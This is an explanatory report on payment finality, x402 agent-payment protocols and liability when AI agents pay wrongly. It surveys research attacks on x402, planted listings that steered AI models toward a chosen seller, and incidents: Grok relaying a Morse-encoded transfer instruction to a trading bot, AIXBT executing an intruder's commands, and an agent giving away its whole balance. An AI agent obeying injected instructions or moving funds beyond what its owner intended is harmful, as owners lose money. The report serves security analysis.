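Some chains have deterministic finality, meaning a block is final as soon as it joins the chain. On Algorand, for example, a group of participants votes on each block, and the block joins the chain once it has enough votes. B doesn't have to choose a depth or estimate α. But if too few voters respond, such a chain stops adding blocks, and B faces liquidity risk from the delay instead of credit risk from a reversal.

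Ethereum combines the two approaches. A new block's finality is probabilistic until votes by the network's validators finalise the block, which normally takes 13 to 19 minutes according to Optimism's *Transaction finality*. *Categorical Settlement Attestation Format for Agentic-Payment Flows* (Hopley, 2026) calls Ethereum's finality "probabilistic" and "depth-based", which describes only the period before the block is finalised. If a finalised block were reversed, validators with at least a third of all the currency staked on Ethereum could lose their deposits.

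### What a rollup's early confirmation is worth

Base is a rollup, a chain that keeps its own ledger and posts its records to another chain, in this case Ethereum. A single program called the sequencer orders the transfers and builds the blocks. Because no other producers compete with it, the risk falls in steps rather than along the smooth curve of e^(−αk).

Base's *Transaction finality* gives the timing of these steps. About 200 milliseconds after A submits its transfer, the sequencer has put it in a block and sent the block to other computers. After about two minutes, a batch containing the transfer has reached Ethereum, and after about 20 minutes, Ethereum has finalised that batch. Timings differ somewhat on other rollups. Arbitrum also gives a provisional order in under a second, and its transfers become final on Ethereum after roughly 12 to 15 minutes.

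For the first two minutes, B relies on the sequencer's operator. The early confirmation means that the operator has received the transfer, given it a place in the order and calculated the result. B's wallet shows the 100 USDC, and B can spend it. However, Optimism, whose software many rollups use, acknowledges that the sequencer can drop a transfer until its data reaches Ethereum. Celo, which runs another rollup, points out that the standard Optimism design imposes no penalty for dropping transfers.

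After an early confirmation, how long B must trust the operator depends on how often the chain posts its data. Optimism's own chain does so every few minutes, but operators of other chains may wait several hours to save on fees. The standard settings allow a delay of up to 12 hours.

Base reports that fewer than 0.00000002% of its transactions have been caught in a reorganisation, and none after their batch had reached Ethereum. At that rate, about 0.03 reversals would be expected among the 138 million x402 payments that Chainalysis counted. Most of this record predates the switch to 200-millisecond blocks, though, and it comes from a period when the operator behaved honestly and kept control of its systems.

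Reversals would also come in clusters, which an average doesn't show. If someone took over the sequencer, every payment still waiting to reach Ethereum could disappear at once. At present, x402 sellers would lose very little. At the pace Jin and colleagues measured in the summer of 2026, a two-minute window holds about 540 x402 payments worth $30 in total. A seller of ten-cent data has no reason to wait 20 minutes, but a seller delivering $50,000 of computing does.

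B's payment on Base is technically final long before a standard withdrawal to Ethereum would finish. The week sometimes quoted for rollup payments to become final is the waiting time for withdrawals. Moving tokens from Optimism's chain to Ethereum through its standard bridge takes at least seven days, while Base's own waiting period is now five days, or one day when two kinds of proof support the withdrawal. If B needs the money on Ethereum sooner, it has a liquidity problem, and it can pay an outside service to advance the funds.

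### Which transfers the law protects

A court may still order B to return a payment that is technically final. Legislators have mostly given protection against such orders to payments made through particular systems. An ordinary USDC transfer on Base doesn't pass through any system designated under the EU's Settlement Finality Directive.

American law has a similar gap. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted, a bank transfer pays a debt when the payee's bank accepts the payment order for the payee. The article covers Fedwire, CHIPS, instant transfers between businesses and ACH credits. But it applies only to orders sent to banks, and A sends its signed transfer to a ledger.

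The closest American rules for tokens are in Article 12, which the Code's drafters added in 2022 and most states have since adopted. Someone who gains control of a token, gives value for it, acts in good faith and knows of no competing claim can keep it free of such claims. If A had paid B with stolen USDC, the victim generally could not recover the tokens from an innocent B. But Article 12 does not specify when a transfer of tokens discharges a debt. That depends on the contract, which for an x402 purchase usually has few terms. Li and colleagues report that a server's payment request names the resource, amount, token, chain, recipient and expiry time. It has no dedicated field for when the buyer counts as having paid.

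Bankruptcy can also undo a payment. In the United States, a trustee can sometimes recover payments that a failed firm made to its creditors in the 90 days before it filed. Suppose A's owner files for bankruptcy a month after the market report. B has already passed on $95 to C, and the trustee asks B for $100. B is fairly safe in practice, because payments in the ordinary course of business are usually exempt, as are those below $8,575 in business bankruptcies. The rule also usually excludes payments made before the work, because no debt existed yet. Sellers that deliver on credit and receive large sums later are the most exposed.

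According to *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, by the lawyers Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from US bank accounts, has not been extended to payments that take place entirely in crypto. A stablecoin payment may therefore come with neither a legal guarantee that it will stand nor the dispute rights that consumers have with bank transfers.

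The EU may close part of the gap. On 4 December 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted proposal for a Regulation on settlement finality*, the regulation would clarify how the rules apply to systems based on distributed ledgers (shared databases such as blockchains), including when a payment becomes final. The law firm Ashurst reported timing estimates of 2027 to 2029 for the wider package and warned that legislators might change it substantially. Systems would still need to be designated, so recording a payment on a public blockchain would not be enough to protect it.

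### Why the IMF note lists this as a risk

Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in their April IMF note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, list "DLT settlement without legal finality" among the risks from agent payments (DLT is distributed ledger technology). They trace the risk to designers who launch such systems without legal recognition of settlement, which leaves users and intermediaries exposed to reversals or losses in an insolvency. They see a case for public intervention because the law has gaps and differs between countries.

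A mismatch between a payment's status on the ledger and its status in law can hurt either side. If a court orders B to repay A's 100 USDC, B may already have spent it. If B has vanished, A cannot have the ledger entry reversed and has no practical way to collect on the judgment. An agent can also make many such payments before anyone notices a mistake, which is one reason Davidovic and Tourpe want fixed checks before money moves.

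Their note is less consistent about how payment systems work. It groups distributed ledgers with central bank systems and card networks as infrastructures in which "legal finality is guaranteed". That contradicts both their list of risks and a later footnote, where they write that legal finality on such ledgers depends on explicit legal recognition. The footnote is right, because a court doesn't have to accept a result just because the ledger followed its own rules.

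International standard-setters addressed the same problem in 2022, in guidance that applied the Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures to stablecoins. They asked important stablecoin systems to define when a transfer becomes irrevocable on the ledger and to disclose any mismatch between that point and legal finality. x402 is far too small for this guidance to bind it, but a facilitator could publish the same information voluntarily.

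Some developers want to record settlement status in a form that programs can read. Hopley's proposal has three values: SETTLED, PENDING_FINALITY and REVERSED. Hopley rejects confirmation counts as a substitute, so that auditors see a clear status. The proposal is an individual internet draft, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and has no standing as a standard. This version was set to expire on 1 December 2026.

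Under Hopley's scheme, SETTLED means the payment is final enough for the record issuer's risk model. One facilitator might wait for one block and another for 20 minutes. Hopley also links the label to duties under EU law, but these links are Hopley's own reading and at least one looks mistaken. The draft cites Article 89 of the EU's payment services directive for refunds of unauthorised payments, but that article deals with late or faulty execution, and the refund rule is in Article 73. Such a record could help people reconstruct what happened, but it can't make a payment legally final.

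### A final transfer of what?

Even when the transfer can no longer be challenged, B still depends on Circle to honor its claim. Under the 2012 principles, payment systems should settle in central bank money where they can, because a central bank will not run out of its own currency. Circle, by contrast, depends on its reserves and on the banks and markets that hold them.

The stablecoin USDC fell below a dollar in March 2023 after a bank holding part of its reserve failed. Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday 10 March, and Circle, which issues USDC, disclosed that evening that about $3.3 billion of the roughly $40 billion reserve was on deposit there. By Saturday, USDC was trading at around 87 cents. On Sunday, the US authorities announced that they would protect all of the bank's depositors, and on Monday the price returned to almost a dollar.

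Even if Circle had lost the entire deposit, the rest of the reserve would have covered about 92 cents per token. The price fell below that level partly because of a lack of liquidity. Banks were closed for the weekend, holders could not readily redeem, and those who needed dollars at once had to accept what buyers offered. The ledger recorded transfers as usual throughout.

If B had received 100 USDC that Saturday and had a $95 bill from C to pay in ordinary dollars, selling the tokens at 87 cents each would have left it $8 short. If C had accepted 95 USDC instead, B would have had no shortfall, but C would have held tokens worth less than a dollar each. Agents that all accept USDC can keep paying one another while its price is down, but an agent that has to sell USDC to buy something with bank money takes a loss.

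A stablecoin holder's redemption rights depend on its location and its relationship with the issuer. Under the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, whose stablecoin rules have applied since June 2024, holders of a token such as USDC have a claim on the issuer and can redeem the token at face value at any time, normally without a fee. In the United States, the GENIUS Act of July 2025 requires issuers to hold at least one dollar of permitted reserves per token, publish a redemption policy and set procedures for timely redemption. It also gives holders priority over other creditors if the issuer fails, but does not provide deposit insurance. The act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

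Circle redeems tokens directly for customers who have passed its checks and opened an account, mostly businesses. Other holders usually sell on an exchange at the market price. An agent with only a wallet therefore depends on its owner, or on a service the owner uses, to turn its earnings into dollars. This hardly matters on an ordinary day, but when the market price fell below a dollar in March 2023, holders who had to sell received less than those who could wait for a full dollar.

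Circle can also freeze tokens through a blocklist in the program that runs USDC. A wallet on the list cannot send or receive the token. In August 2022, after the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of crypto payments, Circle froze about $75,000 at the sanctioned addresses. The GENIUS Act requires issuers to be able to carry out lawful orders to freeze, seize or destroy tokens.

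A freeze does not reverse the payment. If Circle blocks B's wallet an hour after A has paid, the ledger still shows the 100 USDC as B's, but B can't use them to pay C. If the block comes between acceptance and settlement, A's signature remains valid but the transfer fails. If several sellers receive their money through one escrow, a block on that escrow would freeze the earnings of all of them, even if only one had dealt with a sanctioned buyer.

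## Do agent-payment protocols tie payment to delivery?

Finality protects the seller, B, because nobody can take back the tokens once B holds them, but A must then rely on B to deliver. Delivery versus payment works by linking a record of the payment to a record of the delivery. An x402 purchase has only the first, because the blockchain records A's payment but not the ordinary web response that delivers what A bought.

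### One purchase, message by message

Suppose B sells a data query for one cent and A wants it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, describe how a fixed-price x402 payment normally runs:

1. A's software asks B's server for the data.
2. B's server refuses with the web code 402, "Payment Required", and attaches its terms, for example one cent in USDC on Base, payable to B's wallet within 60 seconds.
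3. A signs a payment authorisation and repeats the request with the authorisation attached. The signature covers A's wallet, B's wallet, the amount, the period of validity and a nonce, a number that the USDC program accepts only once from each wallet.
4. B's server sends the authorisation to a facilitator for verification. The facilitator checks the signature, compares the amount and recipient with B's terms, and looks up A's balance.
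5. B runs the query but keeps the result for now.
6. B asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain, pays the network fee and tells B whether the payment went through.
7. B sends A the data.

The problem arises between steps 4 and 6. Hwang and Choi named this interval the Two-Phase Gap in *Exploiting the Two-Phase Gap in the x402 Protocol for Autonomous AI Payments*, a poster from the 2026 NDSS security conference. Verification doesn't reserve A's money or use up the nonce, as the crypto research firm Four Pillars points out. By the time B asks for settlement, A's wallet may be empty, the authorisation may have expired, or another request may have used it. A card authorisation gives the seller more protection, because the bank that issued the card reserves part of the customer's money or credit until the seller collects.

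B can choose when to release the data, and that choice decides who faces principal risk:

| When B releases the data | What B can lose | What A can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after verification | The full price, if settlement fails | Almost nothing |
| After running the query and then settling (the usual order) | The cost of running the query, if settlement fails | The full price, if the data never arrives |
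| After settling first and then running the query | Almost nothing | The full price, if B never runs the query or withholds the data |

Neither party needs to worry much about a one-cent payment. In the chain from A to D, though, B might hire C for $95 as soon as the facilitator had verified A's $100 payment. If that payment then failed to settle, B would still owe C the $95.

### Conditions for a sound purchase

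Two research teams have tried to pin down what a sound x402 purchase must guarantee. Li and colleagues, in their May 2026 study of five attacks, define four properties:

- Authorisation soundness: the seller releases nothing unless a final payment eventually backs it.
- Payment–service correspondence: the number of releases equals the number of settled payments.
- Replay resistance: a signed payment that has obtained one release cannot obtain another.
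- Facilitator k-atomicity: the facilitator never reports a payment as final before it has k confirmations.

In *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) use five invariants, meaning conditions that must always hold. Every delivery needs a confirmed payment from the buyer to the seller. The payment must cover the price, apply to one particular resource and count only once. Expensive work should start only after the payment has settled or the buyer's money is locked.

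The usual x402 sequence fails the last of these conditions whenever the work is expensive. B does the work in step 5, but payment settles only in step 6, and nothing locks A's money in between. The designers accepted this to protect the buyer, who would otherwise pay irreversibly for work that might fail.

### The 5.18% result

Li and colleagues built a test bed with their own buyer, seller and facilitator software, and ran more than 25,000 payment requests through it in 48 configurations. They varied the number of confirmations the seller waited for, the chance of a reversal, the delay between messages and the honesty of the facilitator. Most runs used a local chain or a mathematical model of one. They used Base Sepolia, a test version of Base whose tokens have no value, to get realistic timing.

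With an honest facilitator, sellers released data without receiving a final payment in up to 5.18% of cases. In that configuration, the seller waited for no confirmations and each payment was assigned a 5% chance of reversal, so the result mostly reflects that assumption. Over 5,000 requests, 5.18% is within the chance variation expected around 5%. Reorganisations on Base have been far rarer, and Li and colleagues warn readers not to treat their figure as a measure of how often this happens in live use.

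The losses disappeared when sellers waited for confirmations and the facilitator was honest, but reached 100% when the facilitator falsely approved payments.

### One payment, several deliveries

B can deliver more than once for a single payment even if that payment is never reversed. The USDC program accepts each nonce only once, so A can't pay twice with one signature. But B's server answers web requests separately from the ledger, so it may accept the same payment several times unless it keeps its own record of used payments.

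Three teams measured whether agent-payment protocols tie payment to delivery. Li and colleagues sent 1,000 simultaneous copies of a single $0.001 payment to a public endpoint (an address at which a server answers requests) on Base Sepolia. In the worst round, the endpoint delivered 248 times, but only one payment reached the blockchain. In the team's own test bed, the seller delivered once for every copy until the team added a record of used payments.

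Ling and colleagues tested Coinbase's facilitator with real money on Base, acting as both buyer and seller so that nobody else could lose anything. They ran 50 rounds of 20 simultaneous requests. In 6% of the rounds, the seller delivered twice for one payment, but never more than twice.

Hwang and Choi sent each of seven public services ten copies of the same payment. Five services delivered only once, a demonstration site delivered four or five times, and a service selling financial data delivered between two and ten times. The blockchain recorded one payment in each case.

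The tests used different software and different numbers of copies, so their rates aren't comparable, and none shows how often buyers abuse the gap. Blockchain data can't show this either, because an unpaid second delivery appears only in the seller's own logs. Ling and colleagues found no repeated nonces in the x402 settlements on record, of which only about 0.02% had failed. But they cite one report from a developer whose five simultaneous requests produced four deliveries with the same proof of payment.

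### Other missing links

A's signature covers the price and B's wallet but not the resource A is buying. In all 100 trials that Ling and colleagues ran, a payment signed for one resource unlocked another at the same price. Of the 868 hosts in Coinbase's x402 catalogue, 38% offered more than one resource at the same price.

This gap usually does little harm, because the seller still receives its price and a buyer who wanted the second item could have bought it directly for the same amount. It matters when a seller checks stock or access rights only when it quotes a price. It would also matter in a dispute, since the signature can't show which of two equally priced items A bought.

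The signature doesn't specify who may submit the payment. If an intermediary handling A's request submits the authorisation before B's facilitator does, B's wallet receives the money. But the facilitator's attempt then fails because the nonce has already been used, and B's server treats the request as unpaid. Li and colleagues confirmed on Base Sepolia that a buyer can lose its money this way and still be refused.

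Many sites use caches, which store copies of responses to answer later requests faster, and these can also deliver paid content without payment. Li and colleagues sent 1,000 unpaid requests to a cache in one common configuration, and it returned the paid content every time. When the seller's response included an instruction not to store it, the cache returned paid content to none of the unpaid requests.

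Variable prices add another weakness. Under x402's "upto" scheme, A approves a maximum, and B later collects the actual cost. Sellers of AI-generated text use this scheme because they can't tell in advance how long an answer will be. Checking that A's allowance is large enough doesn't reserve it, so several jobs can rely on the same money. Ling and colleagues tested a deployment built by Thirdweb, a company that makes blockchain tools, with 50 requests against an allowance of one cent. The service completed all 50, but only four payments settled, covering about 2% of the value delivered. Few sellers face this problem so far, because the catalogue contained only 39 resources with variable prices.

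### Protocol faults, software faults and fixes

Ling and colleagues sort faults by who could have avoided them. If every program that follows the specification inherits a fault, the fault lies in the protocol. If one compliant program has the fault and another doesn't, the developers of the first are responsible. Some faults come only from the settings an operator chose.

| Missing guarantee | Where the fault lies | Remedy or fix |
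|---|---|---|
| Each payment buys one particular resource | Protocol: the signed fields leave out the resource | Proposals only |
| Only the chosen facilitator can submit a payment | Protocol: the fixed-price scheme lets anyone submit | One variable-price contract already checks the submitter |
| Each payment buys one delivery | Software: the specification leaves the record of used payments to developers | A partial fix for the Solana blockchain since March 2026 |
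| Delivery waits for settlement | Software and sellers' settings | Some software already does this |
| A variable-price allowance stays available | Protocol: verification reserves nothing | Proposals to lock the maximum first |
| Caches don't store paid responses | Software: the kits give no such instruction | Sellers can add the instruction themselves |

Most sellers install a software kit instead of writing their own payment code, so one mistake in a kit can affect many sellers. Li and colleagues audited three kits and found that none tied a payment to a resource. Coinbase's TypeScript kit settled the payment before releasing the resource, an independent Python kit released the resource first, and a Rust kit did either, depending on its mode. Ling and colleagues examined nine official adapters, which connect x402 to common web frameworks, and found that one skipped settlement whenever the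 seller's server redirected the buyer to another address.

Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators, which together handle 99% of x402 transactions, against eight rules. Four rules cover whether a facilitator approves only valid payments, and four cover what it may submit to a blockchain and how much it may spend doing so. Every facilitator broke at least one rule, and the team found 49 violations in total, amounting to 31 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Many of the tests were on test networks, and the team doesn't claim that thieves had used the vulnerabilities.

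The operators that Wang and colleagues notified, including Coinbase, acknowledged the findings and made changes. According to Four Pillars, operators had fixed some of the faults by July 2026 and were still working on others. The Solana fix in the table keeps a record of pending payments for 120 seconds, so that a second copy of the same payment fails. Gaps in the protocol itself will take longer to close, because wallets, sellers and facilitators all have to adopt a new format. They can agree on one through the x402 Foundation, which began work on 14 July with 40 members.

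### Waiting and remembering

The simplest remedy is for B to hold the data until the payment has enough confirmations. On slower chains, this can delay an agent's next step. In tests by Li and colleagues with 12-second blocks, waiting 12 blocks took a median of 144.5 seconds. Waiting also protects only B, because A has paid irreversibly by then and still has no data.

B can prevent duplicate deliveries by giving each payment a single-use identifier and recording both the identifier and the resource before releasing anything. All of B's servers must share this record and update it in one indivisible step, or two of them might accept the same payment at the same time. They must also keep each entry for longer than the payment stays valid. An honest buyer whose connection drops may send the same payment again, so Hwang and Choi recommend that one payment always lead to one outcome, even if it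 arrives repeatedly.

Ling and colleagues built seller-side defences that included a check for payments that had already been used, limits on each session and settlement at intervals during long answers. The defences added about 28 milliseconds to a one-second request, cut peak capacity by 8.3% and raised the network's processing charge per settlement by 29.5%. None of 500 simulated attacks succeeded, though a trial of that size can't rule out a success rate of up to 0.6%.

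Those defences don't tie a payment to a resource. Doing so requires changing what A signs. Ling and colleagues propose adding a fingerprint of the whole request to the signed message, but the USDC program fixes the fields a payer can sign, so a new field would need another program between the payer and USDC. *Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments*, a design posted on an Ethereum research forum, avoids this by using the existing nonce field. A computes the nonce from the details of the request, so nobody can change those details without invalidating the signature.

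With these remedies, a seller can make sure that one final payment buys one delivery of one resource, but the buyer still has to trust the seller to send it.

### A402: payment that unlocks the result

*A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which B can't collect the money without giving A's side the means to read the result.

A402 uses a payment channel, in which A deposits money on a blockchain and the parties keep their balances off the chain until they close the channel. A service called the vault manages the channel for A. The vault and B's service both run inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that prevent even the machine's owner from reading or altering the program. The processor can also certify to outsiders which program is running.

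Suppose A buys a $100 analysis from B this way. The exchange has four steps:

1. The vault sets aside $100 of A's deposit and sends the request to B.
2. B's protected program produces the analysis and picks a secret number, t. It encrypts the analysis with t and prepares an incomplete signature claiming the $100. It sends both to the vault.
3. The vault checks that t would complete the signature, then signs a payment that depends on B revealing t.
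4. B reveals t. The vault decrypts the analysis, credits B with $100 and forwards the analysis to A.

The vault can check the signature in step 3 without knowing t, because B also sends T = t·G. Here G is a publicly known point on an elliptic curve, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from T to t. The incomplete signature contains a number ŝ, and the complete one contains

s = ŝ + t

If the vault stops responding before step 4, B can complete the signature itself and claim the money on the blockchain. That publishes s. The vault already has ŝ, so it can compute the key, t = s − ŝ, and decrypt the analysis. If B never responds, the $100 returns to A's available balance after a time limit.

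A402's guarantee depends on the chips working as advertised and the manufacturer's certificates being genuine. It does not cover side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing or power use, although researchers have repeatedly used them to break protected environments. A402 also assumes that the blockchain eventually accepts valid transactions, and that someone watches for attempts to close a channel with an outdated balance.

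Another weakness is that the formal guarantee covers the exchange between the vault and B, but not delivery from the vault to A. If the vault's operator blocks the vault's messages after B has revealed t, B gets its $100 but A does not receive the analysis. A can recover the channel's remaining balance without the vault's help, but not the price of that request.

In tests, A402 handled up to 2,875 requests per second and took 0.34 to 0.37 seconds for each. All the components ran on one powerful server with simulated network delays, and a fixed pause of 0.2 seconds stood in for the work. The results therefore show that the protocol itself adds little delay, but not how it would perform between companies on the open internet or with a large AI model inside the protected environment.

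Opening and closing a channel on Ethereum cost $3.35 at the prices the A402 team assumed, compared with $95.02 for 100 separate payments, so a channel is cheaper from the fourth purchase onwards. But most x402 payments don't run on Ethereum itself. Wang and colleagues studied 119 million transactions on Base and Solana and put total fees at about $202,000, or roughly 17 cents per hundred transactions. A seller there would save very little money by adopting A402, so the main reason to adopt it is protection against non-delivery.

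### What no proof can show

In 1999 Pagnia and Gärtner showed that two parties who don't trust each other can't guarantee a fair exchange without a trusted third party. A402 gives much of that role to a chip manufacturer. *Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments* gives it to a blockchain program, which holds A's money until B supplies a mathematical proof that a particular AI model produced the answer. If no proof arrives by the deadline, A can take its money back.

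In tests on Base Sepolia, each such proof took between 2 and 22 seconds to produce and cost about $0.018 to settle, nearly twice the price of a one-cent query. Grouping requests can reduce the settlement cost to fractions of a cent. On ordinary hardware, the method works for models with up to a few tens of millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A fraud filter can be that small, but a model that could write the market report would have to be far larger.

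Even a perfect proof of execution would leave A unsure of the report's quality. It would show that an agreed program ran on an agreed input and produced a certain output, but the program might be badly designed, and the sales figures it read might be wrong. If B's program requests data from C, the proof can show what C sent but not whether it was true. A proof also can't establish that a report is well argued or useful to A's owner, since people can disagree about both.

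A program can easily check some requirements, such as whether a file has 10,000 rows, whether code passes tests agreed in advance, or whether a quotation appears in a named document. A and B could make payment depend on such checks, but B would then have a reason to pass them and neglect any requirements the checks don't cover.

With commercial AI models, buyers may not know which model they got. The proof refers to a fixed mathematical description of a model. To confirm that this description matches the model B advertises, someone has to rebuild the description from the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. If the weights are secret, outsiders can't do this and have to judge the model by testing its answers.

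The buyer may also be unable to see the quantity it is paying for. Many AI models write long chains of reasoning that the seller pays to generate and the buyer never receives. Suppose an easy request and a hard one produce answers of the same length, but the easy one costs B one cent and the hard one costs nine. If B can charge only by the length of the visible answer, it must charge the same for both. It would lose eight cents on the hard request at a price of one cent, and charge nine times the cost of the easy one at a price of nine. The best compromise is three cents, which is three times the cost of the easy request and a third of the cost of the hard one.

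Ling and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the most expensive way to produce an answer costs R times as much as the cheapest, any price based only on the answer will be wrong by a factor of at least √R for one of those two methods. B could bill for the hidden work instead, but A would have to trust B's meter or a protected chip that counts the work.

An agent can also pay the wrong seller even when every payment guarantee holds. In *Five Attacks*, Li and colleagues added one listing with specially written descriptions to each category of an x402 catalogue and had three AI models choose among the sellers. The models picked the planted listing in roughly 70% of cases. A402 would have ensured that these sellers delivered something before they collected payment, but it wouldn't have helped the agents find a better seller.

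### The facilitator's position

Few sellers use anything like A402, so in practice both sides rely on the facilitator. According to Cloudflare, the facilitator holds no customer funds, and a seller can do without one by connecting to the blockchain directly. In a fixed-price payment, the facilitator can't change the amount or the recipient, because A's signature covers both.

The facilitator can still cause losses by misreporting whether a payment has settled. If it tells B that a payment has settled when it hasn't, B hands over the data without being paid. A loses out if the facilitator reports a failure and the payment then settles, which can happen even when everyone acts honestly. Ling and colleagues describe facilitators that stop waiting before the blockchain has confirmed a payment and report that it failed. The payment goes through moments later, after B has already turned A away.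 A has no direct way to check what the facilitator told B.

The x402 protocol doesn't require a facilitator to hold capital, post collateral or compensate anyone for a wrong report. CHIPS, by contrast, made its members post collateral and share the loss if one failed to pay. Four Pillars describes x402 verification as closer to a prediction than to a card authorisation, because the facilitator reports that a payment looks possible without promising that it will happen. If the prediction is wrong, B bears the loss unless it has a separate contract with the facilitator.

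Facilitators also take some risk, because they pay network fees even when payments fail. Wang and colleagues traced about $5,800 in fees to failed submissions. This is a small sum, but an attacker could increase it.

A mistake at one facilitator can affect many sellers at once. Ling and colleagues found that a single settlement system served 195 of 263 active sellers on Base, or 74%. They inferred this from shared accounts on the blockchain and couldn't confirm that one company runs the whole system.

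Four Pillars, which may invest in projects it writes about, argues that an operator with capital should guarantee each transaction. The operator could settle the payment before the work starts and refund the buyer if the work fails, which would protect the seller against non-payment and the buyer against non-delivery. It would need cash for refunds, staff to judge disputes and fees to cover its losses. Card networks already work this way, but their fees make ten-cent sales impractical.

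## Who bears the loss when an agent's payment was a mistake?

Suppose agent A pays B $100 for a market report that A's owner never wanted. If the payment is final, B can safely use the money to pay the $95 it owes C, and the owner loses $100 unless B agrees to a refund or a court orders one. If the payment is reversible, the owner can get the $100 back, but B may already have spent it. B, or the bank that paid B, risks bearing the loss until the dispute period ends, which takes about four months for cards.

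B could protect itself by holding each payment for those four months, but it would then have to use its own money to pay C, on a job that earns B $5. Sellers that accept reversible payments therefore need spare cash, higher prices or a bank willing to take on the risk.

### How a chargeback moves the loss

A disputed card payment involves the buyer, the seller, the issuer (the bank that issued the card) and the acquirer (the bank that collects card payments for the seller). If A's owner disputes the $100, the issuer usually credits the owner and claims the money from the acquirer through the card network. The acquirer then takes it from B. B can contest the claim with evidence such as the order and proof of delivery.

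At the standard online rate, B received $96.80 from the sale and paid $95 of it to C. A $100 chargeback leaves B with a net loss of $98.20 if the acquirer keeps its original fee. Most acquirers also charge a fee for the dispute.

| Outcome | Who bears the $100 |
|---|---|
| The owner loses the dispute | The owner |
| The owner wins and B can repay | B |
| The owner wins but B has gone out of business | The acquirer |
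| The issuer refunds the owner but misses the network's deadline for claiming the money back | The issuer |

The acquirer has in effect lent B the money until the dispute period ends. To limit this credit risk, acquirers often hold back part of a new seller's income.

Agents give buyers more reasons to dispute charges. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, a consumer who merely dislikes what an agent chose has an incentive to call the purchase a delivery failure. Sellers with many chargebacks risk penalties or losing their card service. Large sellers can pass some of this risk to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones rarely have the bargaining power.

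### Citibank pays off Revlon's loan

A payer who can't reverse a payment may still be able to sue for the money. On 11 August 2020, Citibank accidentally used its own funds to pay off all the principal still outstanding on a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, and it then sued to get the money back.

Citibank handled payments on the loan for the lenders. *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, describes what went wrong. Citibank meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest and move $894 million of principal into an internal account. Its software sent every payment out of the bank unless staff entered the internal account in three fields, and they filled in only one. Three people approved the transaction, all believing one field was enough. A final warning said money would leave the bank but didn't say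 how much. The employee who saw it expected the interest to leave and clicked "yes".

Citibank discovered the error the next morning and began asking for the money back that afternoon. Revlon was widely thought to be insolvent, and its loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so the lenders had good reason to keep a full repayment. Managers for about 200 lenders returned roughly $385 million, but ten managers for another 126 lenders refused to return about $500 million.

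New York law normally requires people to return money they receive by mistake. An exception called discharge for value covers creditors who receive what a debtor owes them. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York (2021) found that Revlon's lenders honestly believed a mistaken payment was an early repayment by Revlon, and let them keep the money. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2022) lists the conditions the court applied: the lenders were Revlon's creditors, received exactly what it owed them, had done nothing to induce the payment and had no notice of the mistake.

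On 8 September 2022, the Second Circuit overturned that judgment. It held that the lenders had notice of the mistake, and that the exception didn't cover a loan that wasn't due for another three years. The loan agreement required advance notice of any early repayment, and the lenders had received none. Four of the ten managers knew about the principal payment before Citibank asked for it back, but none of the ten had asked Citibank or Revlon about it.

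Nobody reversed the original transfers. Citibank had to sue to get the money back in a separate payment, and it took two years to win the appeal. Citibank knew who had the money, and the trial court quickly barred the lenders from moving it. An agent's owner may know only the recipient's wallet address, and a lawsuit over $100 would cost far more than it could recover.

Under the same rules, if A mistakenly pays B $1,000 for the $100 report, B would normally have to return $900. If A pays a genuine $100 bill that is already due, but A's owner had wanted to pay later, B has a much stronger case for keeping the money. When B is also a program, a court might have to decide whether warning signs in B's data count as notice to the firm that runs B.

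### Transfers that agents got wrong

Lobstar Wilde was an agent with a crypto wallet and a social media account. It used them to send small gifts to people who asked for money. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by the developer pashpashpash, describes how the agent gave away far more than intended. Its software had crashed because a tool name exceeded a 200-character limit. After a restart, the agent read its old conversations and resumed the gifts, but it no longer had a record of the 52 million tokens already in its wallet. Strangers had created the token in its name and given the agent 5% of the supply.

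When someone asked for about $320, the agent bought roughly $300 more of the same token. It checked the balance only after the purchase, mistook the whole balance for its new purchase, and sent it all. Pashpashpash values the transfer at about $450,000, some 1,500 times the intended gift, though the recipient probably could not have sold so many tokens at that price. The owner reports no recovery of the tokens. However, publicity about the mistake increased trading, and the resulting fees helped bring the wallet's balance back above $300,000.

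AIXBT, an agent that comments on crypto markets, lost money by following an intruder's instructions. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003* gives the loss as 55.5 ether, Ethereum's currency, worth about $106,200 on 18 March 2025. The attacker reportedly broke into the control panel and queued two fraudulent instructions, which the agent carried out. The agent's maintainer said the attacker had not manipulated the agent itself, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH*. CyberMaterial, a security news site, reports that the maintainer replaced the keys and reported the attacker's addresses to exchanges. None of these accounts mentions any recovery of the money.

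xAI's chatbot Grok was linked to a wallet run by a trading bot called Bankrbot. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* describes how, on 4 May 2026, a user of the social network X reportedly asked Grok to translate a Morse code message and pass it to Bankrbot. The message was an instruction to transfer 3 billion tokens, and Bankrbot carried it out. The user had first sent the wallet a digital membership pass, which helped unlock the transfer function, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

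Estimates of the amount range from $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr, the company behind the bot, said about 80% of the funds had come back and the rest was in dispute. The blockchain transfer was not reversed, so the recovery depended on somebody sending money back.

These cases are too few to show how often agents make such mistakes, and much of the detail comes from people with a stake in the story. The cases also differ too much for a single label to fit them well. Someone without permission took control of AIXBT. Lobstar Wilde had permission to send gifts but sent the wrong amount. Grok had access to its wallet, but a stranger supplied the instruction.

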